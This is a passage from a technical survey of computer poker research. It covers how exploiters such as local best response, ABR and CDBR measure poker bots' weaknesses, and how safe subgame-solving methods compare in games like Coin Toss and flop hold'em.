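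As in limit hold'em, the bots had large weaknesses that their close match results did not reveal. Match play and LBR also ranked the bots differently, since Slumbot beat Act1 in their match but lost more to LBR.

### Why betting early lowers LBR's winnings

LBR won 619 mbb/g from Hyperborean 2013 when it could choose among 56 bet sizes in all four rounds, and 5,062 mbb/g when it could not bet until the third round. Unlike a perfect player, LBR can win more with fewer options because it chooses greedily, looking one action ahead.

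A bot that always calls makes the problem easy to see. The best response is to wait until all the cards are out and then go all-in with any hand that is more likely than not to win. This means betting 200 big blinds on about half of all hands, winning three quarters of those bets and losing the rest, for an average of

1/2 × (3/4 − 1/4) × 200 = 50 big blinds per hand.

LBR's formula assumes that nobody will bet later, so it gives no value to waiting. Going all-in therefore has the highest value as soon as LBR's probability of winning rises above one half, even when waiting would earn more. Suppose LBR has a 60% chance of winning before the flop, and later cards will change this to 90% or 30% with equal probability. Going all-in at once earns (0.6 − 0.4) × 200 = 40 big blinds on average. By waiting, LBR could bet only in the good case and earn about 1/2 × (0.9 − 0.1) × 200 = 80.

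In the actual test against this strategy, LBR won 34 big blinds per hand when it used the FCPA actions in all rounds and 49 when it waited until the third round to use them. Early betting has a second drawback against real bots, because a large bet before the flop often makes the bot fold a hand that it would have put more money on later.

Extra bet sizes can also reduce the winnings of a greedy player such as LBR. LBR won 4,020 mbb/g against Slumbot with FCPA but only 3,763 with 56 bets in the same two rounds.

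### Losses from cards and losses from bets

When LBR makes only bets that belong to Hyperborean's abstraction, the bot never has to translate a bet, so translation errors can't contribute to its losses. Lisý and Bowling attributed the losses in this setting to card abstraction because they considered recent competition bots to be generally well converged within their abstract games. Hyperborean 2014 lost 4,789 mbb/g in this setting and 4,675 when LBR could use 56 bets, most of them outside the abstraction. The difference is within the margin of error. For Hyperborean 2013, the outside bets raised the loss by about 320 mbb/g, from 4,743 to 5,062.

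Lisý and Bowling did not know the exact betting abstractions of Slumbot and Act1, but abstractions almost always include the FCPA actions. Slumbot lost the most when local best response used only those actions. Act1's loss grew by about 700 mbb/g when local best response used 56 bets instead of FCPA, although some of the 56 may also have been in Act1's abstraction.

So most of LBR's winnings against these bots came from how they grouped hands. Their translation may still be flawed, because LBR finds only some of a strategy's weaknesses and another exploiter might gain more from unusual bets.

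### The Full Cards bot

The fifth bot in the experiment, Full Cards, used no card abstraction, so it distinguished every hand. Its abstraction contained only the FCPA actions, and it played with smaller stacks of 100 big blinds. Because there were so few bets, the researchers could compute an exact best response within the abstraction. That response won only 90 mbb/g against Full Cards.

LBR, restricted to the same actions, lost 536 ± 87 mbb/g. With only fold and call, it lost 424 mbb/g when it used its calculation in every round and 819 mbb/g when it used it only in the last two. LBR probably lost because it assumes that no more money will go in. It calls or bets with hands that would be profitable under that assumption, then faces further well-chosen bets from its opponent.

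A negative result for LBR is almost uninformative, because every strategy's exploitability is at least zero. It shows only that LBR, with the actions it was allowed, failed to find a weakness. Timbers and colleagues note that the result is sensitive to the allowed actions, citing another fixed strategy against which LBR's result ranged from −867 to 46 mbb/g.

When LBR used 56 bets in the last two rounds, the result reversed and it won 2,403 ± 87 mbb/g from Full Cards. The cards and the bot's strategy were the same, but the bot now had to translate bets outside its abstraction. It used hard translation, which always maps a given bet to the same bet in the abstraction. Soft translation, which is harder to exploit because it chooses at random between neighbouring bets, reduced LBR's winnings to 1,981 ± 224, a modest improvement at best. An exploiter does not need many unusual bets. With hard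 translation, LBR won 1,849 using only fold, call, the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

Hyperborean lost thousands of mbb/g even without bet translation, whereas Full Cards lost over 2,000 with translation but at most 90 without it. A developer with limited memory has to choose between more card detail and more bet sizes, and Lisý and Bowling found heavy losses either way. They concluded that closely approximating equilibrium in no-limit hold'em would need "a substantial paradigm shift". Agents that solve for the opponent's actual bet during play avoid translating it.

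### Approximate best response

LBR's weakness is its crude estimate of what happens after the next action. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with an estimate learned by a neural network. Once the bot's strategy is fixed, the bot becomes part of the environment, so finding a best response is an ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning problem. They call the general approach approximate best response (ABR). Their algorithm, ISMCTS-BR, combines the learned network with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many continuations.

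At each decision, the algorithm works as follows.

1. It computes the exact range of the opponent by Bayes' rule, as LBR does, and samples a hand from it.
2. It simulates the rest of the hand. At its own decisions, it picks actions using a formula that favours those with good results so far, those that the network recommends, and those it has rarely tried. At the opponent's decisions, it samples from the opponent's strategy.
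3. When the simulation reaches a new situation, the network supplies an estimated value in place of LBR's assumption of checks and calls. The search uses this value to update the actions that led there.
4. After many simulations, it chooses an action according to how often the search tried each one.

The outcomes of complete games then train the network to estimate values, and the search's choices train it to recommend actions. ABR's winnings are a lower bound for the same reason as LBR's. If the opponent's strategy is slow to query, the simulations can use an approximation of it, which may weaken the response but leaves the bound valid.

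Timbers and colleagues first tested ABR on strategies that ignore their cards. Against a bot that always calls in no-limit hold'em, ABR won 49.7 big blinds per hand, about the same as LBR's best result of 49.0. Against a bot that calls half the time and otherwise raises at random, ABR won 47.9, much more than LBR's best of 24.4. LBR's assumption is exactly right for a bot that only calls, but not for one that raises.

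ABR's improvement over LBR takes much more computation. LBR runs on ordinary processors and needs no training, whereas ABR must learn a new response for every opponent, and each experiment used about 132 of Google's specialized machine-learning chips.

ABR's training time provides some information that a single exploitability figure does not. In Leduc hold'em, always folding has nearly the same exploitability as the strategy from seven iterations of CFR+ (1 and 1.01, respectively). ABR took longer to learn to exploit the CFR+ strategy, which suggests that its flaws are harder to find.

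The bound also depends on how well the exploiter is trained. In Go, ISMCTS-BR won roughly 20% and 40% of its games against two versions of AlphaZero, which searches with 800 simulations before each move. The researchers then began training against AlphaZero with one simulation per move and gradually raised the number to 800. This brought the win rate to around 90%, which showed that the earlier figures had greatly understated how exploitable AlphaZero was.

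### Continual depth-limited best response

*Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) presents an exploiter called CDBR. It builds the game tree a few actions ahead and fixes the bot's strategy within that part. Beyond the depth limit, a value function estimates what each hand is worth if both players follow an equilibrium from there on. CDBR finds the strategy that wins most under these assumptions, plays its action, and repeats the process further down the tree without changing its earlier choices.

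An ordinary best-response program would need only one pass through such a tree. CDBR needs repeated iterations of CFR+, because the values at the depth limit depend on both players' ranges there, and CDBR's own range changes with its strategy.

The value function does not depend on the opponent, so one trained network works against any bot. With an exact value function and an exact solver, CDBR is guaranteed to win at least the value of the game, which is zero on average over both seats. LBR has no such guarantee. CDBR's estimate is pessimistic because equilibrium play is the hardest continuation the bot could offer after the depth limit, and later mistakes by the bot can only increase CDBR's winnings. Errors in the value function and the solver weaken the guarantee by corresponding amounts.

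In Leduc hold'em, Milec and colleagues tested both exploiters on strategies from short runs of CFR. LBR could no longer win against the strategy after 34 iterations, and it did worse as iterations increased. CDBR never fell below zero. Against a player who acts at random, CDBR achieved 74.4% of the best response's gain when looking one action ahead and 97.1% when looking five ahead, while ABR achieved 98%.

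Looking further ahead does not always help CDBR. A deeper search may lead it to steer the game towards a small early mistake by the bot and away from a much bigger one.

### Three exploiters against Slumbot

All three exploiters have played Slumbot, but not the same version. Jackson gave Timbers and colleagues, the ABR team, the data files for Slumbot 2016. They combined these with newer code and a configuration that he thought best matched the original. Milec and colleagues received the same version, and Jackson confirmed that it differed from the one LBR had originally played.

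| Exploiter | Slumbot version | Actions and rounds | Winnings (mbb/g) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBR | 2016 original | 56 bets, rounds 1–4 | 763 ± 84 |
| LBR | 2016 original | FCPA, rounds 3–4 | 4,020 ± 115 |
| ABR | reconstruction | FCPA, rounds 1–4 | 1,259, no interval given |
| LBR | reconstruction | FCPA | 1,388 ± 150 |
| CDBR | reconstruction | FCPA | 1,774 ± 137 |

Timbers and colleagues compared ABR's 1,259 with the earlier LBR figures. ABR won more than LBR did when LBR could bet in every round, but far less than LBR did when it waited until later rounds to bet. They attributed LBR's high results to hand-tuning based on poker knowledge, which ABR did not need. But when Milec and colleagues later forced LBR to call in the first two rounds against the reconstructed Slumbot, this no longer increased its winnings. The gap between ABR's 1,259 and LBR's 4,020 may therefore be due more to differences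 between the two Slumbots than to differences between the exploiters.

Against the reconstruction, CDBR won more than LBR, by a margin larger than the statistical error. ABR won slightly less than LBR, although it used far more computation. Even ABR's result is well above 750 mbb/g, so both versions of Slumbot were more exploitable than folding every hand. The size of the gap is unknown because none of the exploiters gives an upper bound.

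### Newer exploiters and measurements

CDBR cannot plan for mistakes that the bot makes beyond the depth limit. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) demonstrate this in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* with a tiny version of Battleships, in which each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two grid. The opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the best response is to hide the ship there. If CDBR's lookahead includes only one or two of the opponent's moves, it assumes that the later shots will be optimal and misses this advantage. Its win rate is then 0.25, the value of the game. With three moves, the rate rises to 1.

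Their own method, ABD, uses the opponent's real strategy both within and beyond the lookahead limit. At the limit, the exploiter chooses one of a few prepared strategies for the rest of the game, based on estimates from simulated play against the opponent. Because the opponent's strategy is fixed throughout, a single backward pass finds the best choice. ABD won every game of the small Battleships at every depth.

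In Leduc hold'em, ABD had two prepared strategies, one that only checks or folds and one that bets or calls whenever it can. Against an opponent that never put in chips voluntarily before the public card appeared and never checked or folded afterwards, CDBR won 1 chip per hand and ABD won 2.3. When the opponent instead folded to every bet in the second round, CDBR again won 1 and ABD won 4.2. Against 1,000 randomly generated strategies, the two were nearly equal, with 2.475 for CDBR and 2.536 for ABD. Most of ABD's advantage therefore came from exploiting specific late mistakes. The experiments covered Leduc and Battleships, so they do not show how much ABD would win from a bot in full hold'em.

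Other recent work also uses small games, where researchers can compute best responses exactly. *AlphaExploitem* (2026), on an agent that learns to exploit weak play, reports winnings as a fraction of what a best response would earn, which makes results against weak and strong opponents easier to compare. The best response to random play in Leduc wins 2.375 per hand, which is consistent with the NashConv that Timbers and colleagues gave. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) tests exploiters that try not to become exploitable themselves. It evaluates the strategy in use at every hand by traversing the whole Leduc tree, which removes card luck from the measured winnings.

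In larger games, a learned exploiter is still the usual substitute. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measures an agent for Liar's Poker, a bidding game, by training a standard reinforcement learning program against it. This exploiter won about 1.0 units per round from an early version of the agent and about 0.25 from later versions. Winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2 units per round. The drop suggests that the agent improved, but it could also mean that this exploiter was too weak to find the later versions' flaws, as the Go experiment showed for AlphaZero.

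Slumbot remains a standard opponent in no-limit hold'em. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games*, report that a neural policy trained on a single GPU plays on par with Slumbot's latest version. An even match with that version is weak evidence that a policy is close to equilibrium, given how much the exploiters won from earlier ones.

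## Solving subgames during play: methods and controlled experiments

Hyperborean lost heavily to local best response because it played many different hands alike, and Full Cards lost because it had to translate unfamiliar bets. Late in a hand, a program can avoid both problems because what remains of the game is small enough to solve again in more detail, with the opponent's actual bet included. But unlike a chess program, a poker program that searches from the current position and ignores the other parts of the game may end up more exploitable than if it had not searched at all. From 2014 on, researchers published methods that rule this out.

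### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm use a small game called Coin Toss to explain the difficulty. A coin lands heads or tails with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can sell the coin, which earns 0.50 on average if it landed heads and −0.50 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on, and player 2 either guesses how the coin landed or forfeits. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and wins 1 if it is wrong or if player 2 forfeits, so forfeiting is never better than guessing. The subgame is player 2's decision after player 1 plays on.

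Suppose player 2 guesses heads with probability p and tails otherwise. Playing on is then worth 1 − 2p to player 1 with heads and 2p − 1 with tails. Player 1 takes the better of selling and playing on in each case, for an average of

1/2 × max(0.5, 1 − 2p) + 1/2 × max(−0.5, 2p − 1).

Player 1 averages 0.75 if player 2 always guesses heads, and 0.25 if player 2 always guesses tails. If player 2 guesses heads 25% of the time, playing on is worth the same as selling, and player 1 averages zero. Player 2 cannot do better, because player 1 can guarantee an average of zero by selling every coin. The value of the game is zero, so the formula also gives the exploitability of player 2's strategy.

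Now reverse the selling prices, so that tails earns 0.50 and heads −0.50. The rules and payoffs inside the subgame are the same as before, but player 2 should now guess heads 75% of the time. No method that looks only at the subgame can find the right answer in both cases. (In a later passage, Brown and Sandholm swap the two probabilities and recommend 75% heads for the original game. By the formula above, that strategy would lose 0.50.)

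The example then uses a poor blueprint for the original game. In it, player 1 plays on 3/4 of the time with heads and 1/2 of the time with tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits a quarter of the time. Against that strategy, playing on is worth 0 to player 1 with heads and 0.50 with tails, so the best response is to sell heads and play on with tails, which averages 0.50. A good subgame-solving method should lower that average.

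### Unsafe solving

The most obvious method assumes that both players have followed the blueprint so far. This determines each player's range at the start of the subgame, and the program solves the subgame as if chance had dealt the hands from those ranges.

In Coin Toss, player 1 plays on with heads 0.5 × 3/4 = 0.375 of the time and with tails 0.5 × 1/2 = 0.25 of the time. After player 1 plays on, the coin is heads with probability 0.6, so the solver's strategy for player 2 is to guess heads every time. Player 1 can respond by selling heads and playing on only with tails, which wins 0.75 on average. The blueprint lost at most 0.50, so solving the subgame made player 2 more exploitable. The method is unsafe because it assumes that player 1's range will stay the same when player 2's strategy changes.

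A solver can return an exploitable strategy for a subgame even when the range it assumes for the opponent is exactly correct. *Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2014) shows this with rock-paper-scissors, treated as a game in which player 1 chooses first and player 2 replies without seeing the choice. If player 1 chooses each gesture a third of the time, as in equilibrium, every reply earns zero on average. The solver can therefore return any reply for player 2, including "always rock", which player 1 can beat every time by choosing paper.

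### Re-solving with an opt-out

Burch and colleagues replaced the assumption about player 1's range with a condition on what player 1 can earn. Let CBV(I | σ₂) be the counterfactual best-response value at decision point I: the average amount player 1 wins from there on by playing a best response to σ₂, supposing player 1 had played to reach that point. Let σ₂′ be player 2's blueprint with a new strategy inserted in the subgame. The theorem is that if

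CBV(I | σ₂′) ≤ CBV(I | σ₂)

for every decision point I at the start of the subgame, then e(σ₂′) ≤ e(σ₂). Player 2 plays as before outside the subgame, and entering it has not become more profitable with any hand, so player 1 has nothing new to exploit.

To enforce the condition, the program solves an enlarged version of the subgame.

1. Chance deals the hands in proportion to how often player 1 would reach the subgame with each hand when trying to get there, so player 1's own past choices play no part.
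2. With each hand, player 1 chooses between entering the subgame and opting out for a fixed payoff of CBV(I | σ₂).
3. If player 1 enters, play continues by the ordinary rules.
4. The program solves this game, keeps player 2's strategy and discards player 1's.

Player 1 can always get the opt-out payoff, and player 2 can always hold player 1 to it by repeating the blueprint. In equilibrium, entering is therefore worth no more than opting out, whatever hand player 1 holds, which is the condition in the theorem. In practice, the solver stops before reaching an exact equilibrium. Burch and colleagues proved that re-solving then raises exploitability by at most (n − 1) × εₛ + εᵣ, where n is the number of decision points at the start of the subgame, εₛ is the exploitability of the original subgame strategy in the full game, and εᵣ is that of the new strategy in the enlarged subgame.

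In Coin Toss, the opt-out payoffs are 0 for heads and 0.50 for tails. Player 2 satisfies both conditions by guessing heads at least half the time and tails at least a quarter of the time. An even split qualifies and has an exploitability of 0.25. But re-solving guarantees only that the result is no worse than the blueprint. The blueprint also qualifies, despite its pointless forfeits, so the solver may return it unchanged.

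Re-solving, the safe method, was originally developed partly to save memory. A program can discard its strategy for a subgame, keep only the values at the subgame's start, and rebuild the strategy when play gets there. Burch and colleagues tested this in Leduc hold'em with a strategy exploitable for less than 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chips per hand. They deleted the strategy for the whole second betting round and rebuilt it. With re-solving, exploitability fell towards zero in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of CFR iterations. With an unsafe method, it levelled off at about 0.080 chips per hand no matter how long the solver ran. Re-solving took only about 0.1% longer.

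The same group used the idea in CFR-D, an algorithm that solves a whole game piece by piece and never holds more than the early part of the game and one subgame in memory. They estimated that it could solve limit hold'em in under 16 gigabytes, compared with over 200 terabytes for a complete strategy. But reducing the error to ε takes computation proportional to 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε², because every iteration on the early part must solve all the subgames again. The group considered this too slow for limit hold'em at the time.

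In a third experiment, they used re-solving to improve a bad strategy. They computed a Leduc strategy with a card abstraction in which a player holding a jack could not tell a queen from a king on the board, and a player holding a king could not tell a jack from a queen. This strategy was exploitable for 0.382 chips per hand. They then solved the second round without the abstraction. Safe re-solving reduced exploitability to 0.33 within 200 iterations and to between 0.23 and 0.29 after 2,000, while the unsafe method settled at 0.39. But in matches against the original strategy, the unsafe method won about 0.004 chips per hand more than the safe one, so testing only by playing matches would have favored the more exploitable method.

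### Maxmargin

Moravcik, Schmid and colleagues (2016), in *Refining Subgames in Large Imperfect Information Games*, objected that re-solving may return the original strategy even when much stronger ones exist. They defined the subgame margin, which measures how much worse off player 1 is at a decision point than before:

M(I) = CBV(I | σ₂) − CBV(I | σ₂′).

Re-solving only requires every margin to be at least zero, whereas maxmargin makes the smallest margin as large as possible. To do this with CFR, the program subtracts the opt-out payoffs from all results in the subgame and lets player 1 choose which hand to start with. Player 1 picks the hand with the smallest margin, so player 2 has to raise that margin first.

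In Coin Toss, let h and t be the probabilities that player 2 guesses heads and tails. The margins are 2h − 1 with heads and 2t − 0.5 with tails. Player 2 no longer forfeits, so h + t = 1, and the two margins are equal when h = 5/8 and t = 3/8. Playing on is then worth −0.25 to player 1 with heads and 0.25 with tails. Player 1's best response is to sell with heads and play on with tails, for an average of (0.50 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.375.

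Maxmargin is as safe as re-solving and also guarantees improvement. If a best response enters the subgame at I, exploitability falls by at least the margin times the probability of reaching I when player 1 tries to. In Coin Toss, the margin is 0.25 and the coin lands tails half the time, so exploitability falls by at least 0.125, which is exactly the difference between 0.50 and 0.375.

Both guarantees are relative to the blueprint, which may itself be highly exploitable. Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026), in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*, return to rock-paper-scissors with a blueprint in which player 2 always plays rock. Player 1's opt-out payoffs are then 0 for rock, 1 for paper and −1 for scissors. Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff for scissors down to −1 only by always playing rock, so re-solving and maxmargin must both return the blueprint,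 even though no strategy is more exploitable.

### Gifts

Re-solving and maxmargin use player 1's values at the start of the subgame but ignore what player 1 gave up to get there. In Coin Toss, if player 1 plays on with heads, they earn 0 against the blueprint but would have earned 0.50 by selling. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift. Player 2 can therefore guess tails more often, because playing on with heads is no better than selling unless its value rises by more than 0.50.

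Their method, reach subgame solving, adds up the gifts at all of player 1's earlier decisions and raises the opt-out payoff by that amount. If selling ends the game, the opt-out payoff for heads rises from 0 to 0.50, and the opt-out payoff for tails stays at 0.50. Reach-maxmargin then makes the two margins equal at h = t = 1/2, and exploitability falls to 0.25.

A program that solves each subgame only when it reaches it is as exploitable as if it had solved them all in advance. Several subgames may therefore use the same gift. Brown and Sandholm illustrate this with a version of Coin Toss in which a public chance event follows the decision to play on and leads to one of two identical subgames. The blueprint guesses heads and tails equally often in both. Player 2 could safely guess tails every time in just one of them. A player with heads would then win 1 in that subgame and average 0 in the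 other, so playing on would be worth 0.50, the same as selling. If player 2 did this in both subgames, playing on with heads would be worth 1. The program therefore has to divide the gift between them.

A gift may also be smaller than the blueprint's estimate. If selling led to its own subgame, solving that subgame might reduce the value of selling with heads from 0.50 to 0.25, and the program would not account for this when solving the other subgame. In their experiments, Brown and Sandholm therefore counted only the gifts that a player makes by passing up an action that immediately ends the hand, such as a fold.

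With this cautious estimate of the gifts, they proved a bound for reach-maxmargin. Let M_r(I) be the margin plus the gifts, and π(I) the probability that chance and player 2 lead to I. If a best response to the final strategy σ₂′ reaches I, then

e(σ₂′) ≤ e(σ₂⁻) − π(I) × M_r(I),

where σ₂⁻ is the same strategy with the blueprint put back in this one subgame. The proof in their appendix ends with an additional factor of 1/2 in front of the last term, which the theorem itself lacks. In Coin Toss, the version without the factor is exact, because 0.50 − 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25.

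### Estimated payoffs

All the safe methods so far offer player 1 what a best response would earn against the blueprint. If the blueprint is bad, these payoffs are too high, and player 2 only has to keep player 1 from earning more than them. Brown and Sandholm obtained much better results by offering an estimate of what player 1 would earn if both players played well.

Suppose the estimate is perfect. When player 2 plays optimally in Coin Toss, playing on is worth 0.50 to player 1 with heads and −0.50 with tails. If these values are the opt-out payoffs, player 2 must guess heads at least 1/4 of the time and tails at least 3/4 of the time, and only the optimal strategy does both.

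Poor strategies can still give good estimates of a game's value. In a small hold'em game that Brown and Sandholm solved completely, one player wins 37 mbb/g in equilibrium. They also solved an abstraction 0.02% of the full game's size. A best responder could win 112 mbb/g against the abstraction's strategy for one seat and 21 against its strategy for the other, but the abstraction's estimate of the game's value was 35 mbb/g, 2 below the true value.

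Using estimates gives up the guarantee that the result is no worse than the blueprint. Let σ₂* be the least exploitable strategy that player 2 can reach by changing only the subgames, and let Δ be the largest error in any estimated payoff. If all actions are public, as bets in poker are, maxmargin with estimated payoffs gives a strategy with

e(σ₂′) ≤ e(σ₂*) + 2Δ.

Solving a subgame with estimates can produce a strategy far better than the blueprint if the errors are small, but a worse one if they are large. The theorem covers maxmargin, but in the experiments re-solving did much better than maxmargin when both used estimates. Brown and Sandholm attribute this to maxmargin's greater tendency to overfit to errors in the model.

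Re-solving can overfit too. Suppose the estimated payoffs are 1 for one hand and 10 for another. One strategy for player 2 changes them to 0.99 and 9.99, while another changes them to 1.01 and 0. Re-solving has to choose the first strategy because the second raises one payoff 0.01 above its estimate, which re-solving doesn't allow. But if the estimate of 10 may be off by 1 or so, the second strategy is clearly better.

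Distributional payoffs deal with this by making each opt-out payoff a random amount that player 1 sees and player 2 does not. The experiments used normal distributions centred on the estimates. With narrow distributions, the method behaves like re-solving, while with wide ones, player 2 minimizes the total that player 1 can earn over all hands. The random payoffs make the enlarged subgame infinite, but Brown and Sandholm proved that the solver still solves it correctly if player 1 enters with the probability that the random payoff is below the current value of entering. Their theorem does not bound exploitability in the original game.

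The table compares the methods in Coin Toss. Re-solving has many solutions, so its exploitability depends on which one the solver returns.

| Method | Opt-out payoffs (heads, tails) | Player 2 guesses heads, tails | Exploitability | Guaranteed no worse than blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | none | 50%, 25% (forfeits 25%) | 0.50 | – |
| Unsafe | none | 100%, 0% | 0.75 | no |
| Re-solving | 0, 0.50 | at least 50%, at least 25% | 0.25 to 0.50 | yes |
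| Maxmargin | 0, 0.50 | 62.5%, 37.5% | 0.375 | yes |
| Reach-maxmargin | 0.50, 0.50 | 50%, 50% | 0.25 | yes |
| Re-solving with perfect estimates | 0.50, −0.50 | 25%, 75% | 0 | only if the estimates are accurate |

### Flop and turn hold'em

Brown and Sandholm then tested these methods in shortened no-limit poker games in which they could calculate exploitability exactly. Flop hold'em ends after the second betting round and turn hold'em after the third, and players have only a few bet sizes. A full strategy takes up 1.1 gigabytes in the small version of flop hold'em, 4 in the large version and 35 in turn hold'em.

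The blueprints for each game distinguished all hands until the last betting round, then grouped them into buckets. In flop hold'em, this reduced the last round's 1,286,792 decision points for each betting sequence to 200, 2,000 or 30,000. In turn hold'em, it reduced 55,190,538 to 200, 2,000 or 20,000. The search began as soon as the last public card or cards appeared and solved the rest of the hand with every hand distinguished. Running the search for every subgame produced the searching agent's complete strategy, so a best response to it could be computed in the game without buckets.

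This comes close to the ideal experiment, in which the blueprint stays fixed and only the search changes. The table gives exploitability in mbb/g for the coarsest and finest blueprints in each game. Theory requires the program to split gifts among all the subgames that might follow. In the rows marked "unsplit", the researchers multiplied the gifts by the number of ways the public cards could come (1,755 in flop hold'em), which weakens the guarantee.

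| Method | Small flop, 200 | Small flop, 30,000 | Large flop, 200 | Large flop, 30,000 | Turn, 200 | Turn, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, no search | 88.7 | 9.1 | 283.7 | 41.4 | 684.6 | 345.5 |
| Unsafe | 14.7 | 0.6 | 65.6 | 396.8 | 130.4 | 79.3 |
| Re-solving | 60.2 | 5.4 | 179.6 | 23.1 | 454.9 | 251.8 |
| Maxmargin | 30.1 | 4.3 | 134.7 | 19.5 | 427.6 | 234.4 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 29.9 | 4.1 | 134.0 | 18.8 | 424.4 | 233.5 |
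| Reach-maxmargin, unsplit | 24.9 | 2.6 | 130.3 | 16.4 | 333.4 | 175.5 |
| Estimates | 11.7 | 2.4 | 52.6 | 30.1 | 120.6 | 76.4 |
| Estimates, distributional | 10.4 | 3.4 | 49.6 | 10.5 | 119.4 | 74.4 |
| Estimates, distributional, reach | 10.2 | 2.3 | 49.3 | 9.8 | 116.8 | 72.6 |
| Estimates, distributional, reach, unsplit | 9.6 | 1.7 | 49.1 | 8.8 | 113.3 | 70.7 |

(The conference version by Brown and Sandholm gives figures ten times larger for small flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets. The smaller figures are more plausible, since the blueprint with only 2,000 buckets was exploitable for 37.4.)

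The method in the last row removed between 79% and 89% of the blueprint's exploitability in all six columns. The strictly safe methods removed less. Reach-maxmargin with split gifts removed two thirds in small flop hold'em with 200 buckets but only a third in turn hold'em with 20,000 buckets.

Unsafe solving was the least predictable method. In small flop hold'em, it had the lowest exploitability of any with 2,000 and 30,000 buckets. In large flop hold'em, it reduced exploitability from 283.7 to 65.6 with 200 buckets and from 165.2 to 38.2 with 2,000. But with 30,000 buckets it raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8, which is higher than the 200-bucket blueprint's exploitability without search. Tests with only the two coarser blueprints would not have revealed this.

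The other methods without a full guarantee also sometimes gave worse results. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, plain estimates did worse than ordinary re-solving (30.1 against 23.1), and distributional payoffs corrected this. In small flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, distributional payoffs made the result worse. Unsplit gifts helped in every column. In a separate test of how far to scale them up, a factor of about 1,000 worked best, and a factor of 100,000 did worse than maxmargin without gifts.

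Search has an advantage here because a program that solves one subgame at a time can distinguish every hand, whereas the blueprint had to group hands into buckets. These games are small enough that a developer could also store a complete solution without buckets, and that strategy would reach very low exploitability without search, as Cepheus does in limit hold'em. The experiment is informative about games whose full strategy is too large to store.

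### Why the choice among safe solutions matters

Kubíček and colleagues found a similar pattern for unsafe solving in Leduc hold'em, Liar's dice and Goofspiel, a bidding card game. For each game, they took 25 blueprints from successive stages of a CFR run and generated another 20 at random. They solved every subgame at a fixed point in the game and computed the exploitability of the result. Unsafe solving did well with poor blueprints but worse as the blueprints improved. Poor blueprints have so much room for improvement that even a flawed subgame solution may help, but such a solution can more easily make a good blueprint worse.

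They also explain why safe methods often improve so little. In the enlarged subgame, player 1 may opt out with every hand. Player 2's strategy inside the subgame then has no effect on the result, so the solver can return a bad strategy as easily as a good one. This is why its solution to Coin Toss can still include forfeits. The real game has no opt-out, and opponents do enter the subgame.

Their remedy makes player 1 enter the subgame with every hand at least occasionally, in proportion to chosen probabilities, and shrinks the frequency of these forced entries towards zero. The solver must then play sensibly against every hand, and its strategy still satisfies the safety conditions. Kubíček and colleagues recommend using the blueprint's range for the proportions. Unsafe solving also relies on this range, but their remedy uses it only to choose among strategies that are already safe.

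In their experiments, this never raised exploitability compared with ordinary safe solving, and sometimes cut it by more than half. Re-solving with the blueprint's range also did at least as well as unsafe solving on the blueprints they tested. However, it may not improve on the blueprint. In Coin Toss, the blueprint's range favours heads, so the method would select 75% heads and 25% tails from the strategies that re-solving permits. Player 2 would stop forfeiting, but exploitability would remain at 0.50.

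Coin Toss also illustrates their result that the best re-solving solution can be less exploitable than any maxmargin solution. Guessing heads and tails equally often is a valid re-solving solution with an exploitability of 0.25, but maxmargin excludes it and gives a strategy with an exploitability of 0.375. Researchers had generally considered maxmargin the better method. In Leduc, Kubíček and colleagues found lower average exploitability with re-solving when both methods used the blueprint's range, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.12). Without the forced entries, maxmargin was often less exploitable, as earlier work had found.

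They then played the methods against each other in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice, where the solver looked only a few moves ahead and used a trained value function beyond that. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and maxmargin did poorly, while in Liar's dice it was the other way round. Re-solving with the blueprint's range did well in both. These match results are only weak evidence about exploitability.

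### Nested solving in place of translation

The same methods let a program respond to a bet that its blueprint lacks. The program builds and solves a subgame that begins after the bet, rather than translating the bet, and adds the solution to its blueprint. If the opponent later makes another unfamiliar bet, the program repeats this inside the new subgame. Brown and Sandholm call this nested subgame solving, and Libratus used it against professionals.

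The blueprint has no strategy after the unfamiliar bet, so it provides no value to use for the opt-out payoffs. A program could use action translation to supply a strategy and compute a best response to it, but any faults in the translation would then affect the payoffs. Brown and Sandholm instead set the payoffs to the estimated value to player 1 of playing as well as possible with the bets in the blueprint. If those bets include some nearly optimal ones, a new bet should not be worth much more to a good player. Because this value is an estimate, the method does not guarantee safety relative to the blueprint.

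Unsafe solving cannot start after the unfamiliar bet, because the blueprint does not specify how often player 1 would make that bet with each hand. The program must go back to the decision before the bet, add the bet to the available actions and solve everything that follows. Brown and Sandholm call this the "expensive" version. If the opponent's first action in the hand is unfamiliar, the program has to solve the entire game again.

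One experiment tested nested solving in a version of flop hold'em with no card abstraction. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot. The other player's blueprint did not include the 0.75 bet, and neither did the subgames that the program solved in response to that bet. For comparison, the experiment measured a randomized form of action translation, the leading technique at the time.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability (mbb/g) |
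|---|---|
| Randomized action translation | 1,465 |
| Re-solving | 150.2 |
| Reach-maxmargin, expensive version | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving, expensive version | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Reach-maxmargin | 119.1 |

Reach-maxmargin reduced exploitability by 92% compared with translation. The differences between the solving methods are small by comparison, so most of the gain came from solving for the actual bet rather than from the choice of method. As with Full Cards, translation was a serious weakness even though the program distinguished every hand. The missing bet was halfway between two bets in the blueprint, where one might expect translation to do little harm.

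### What the small games leave out

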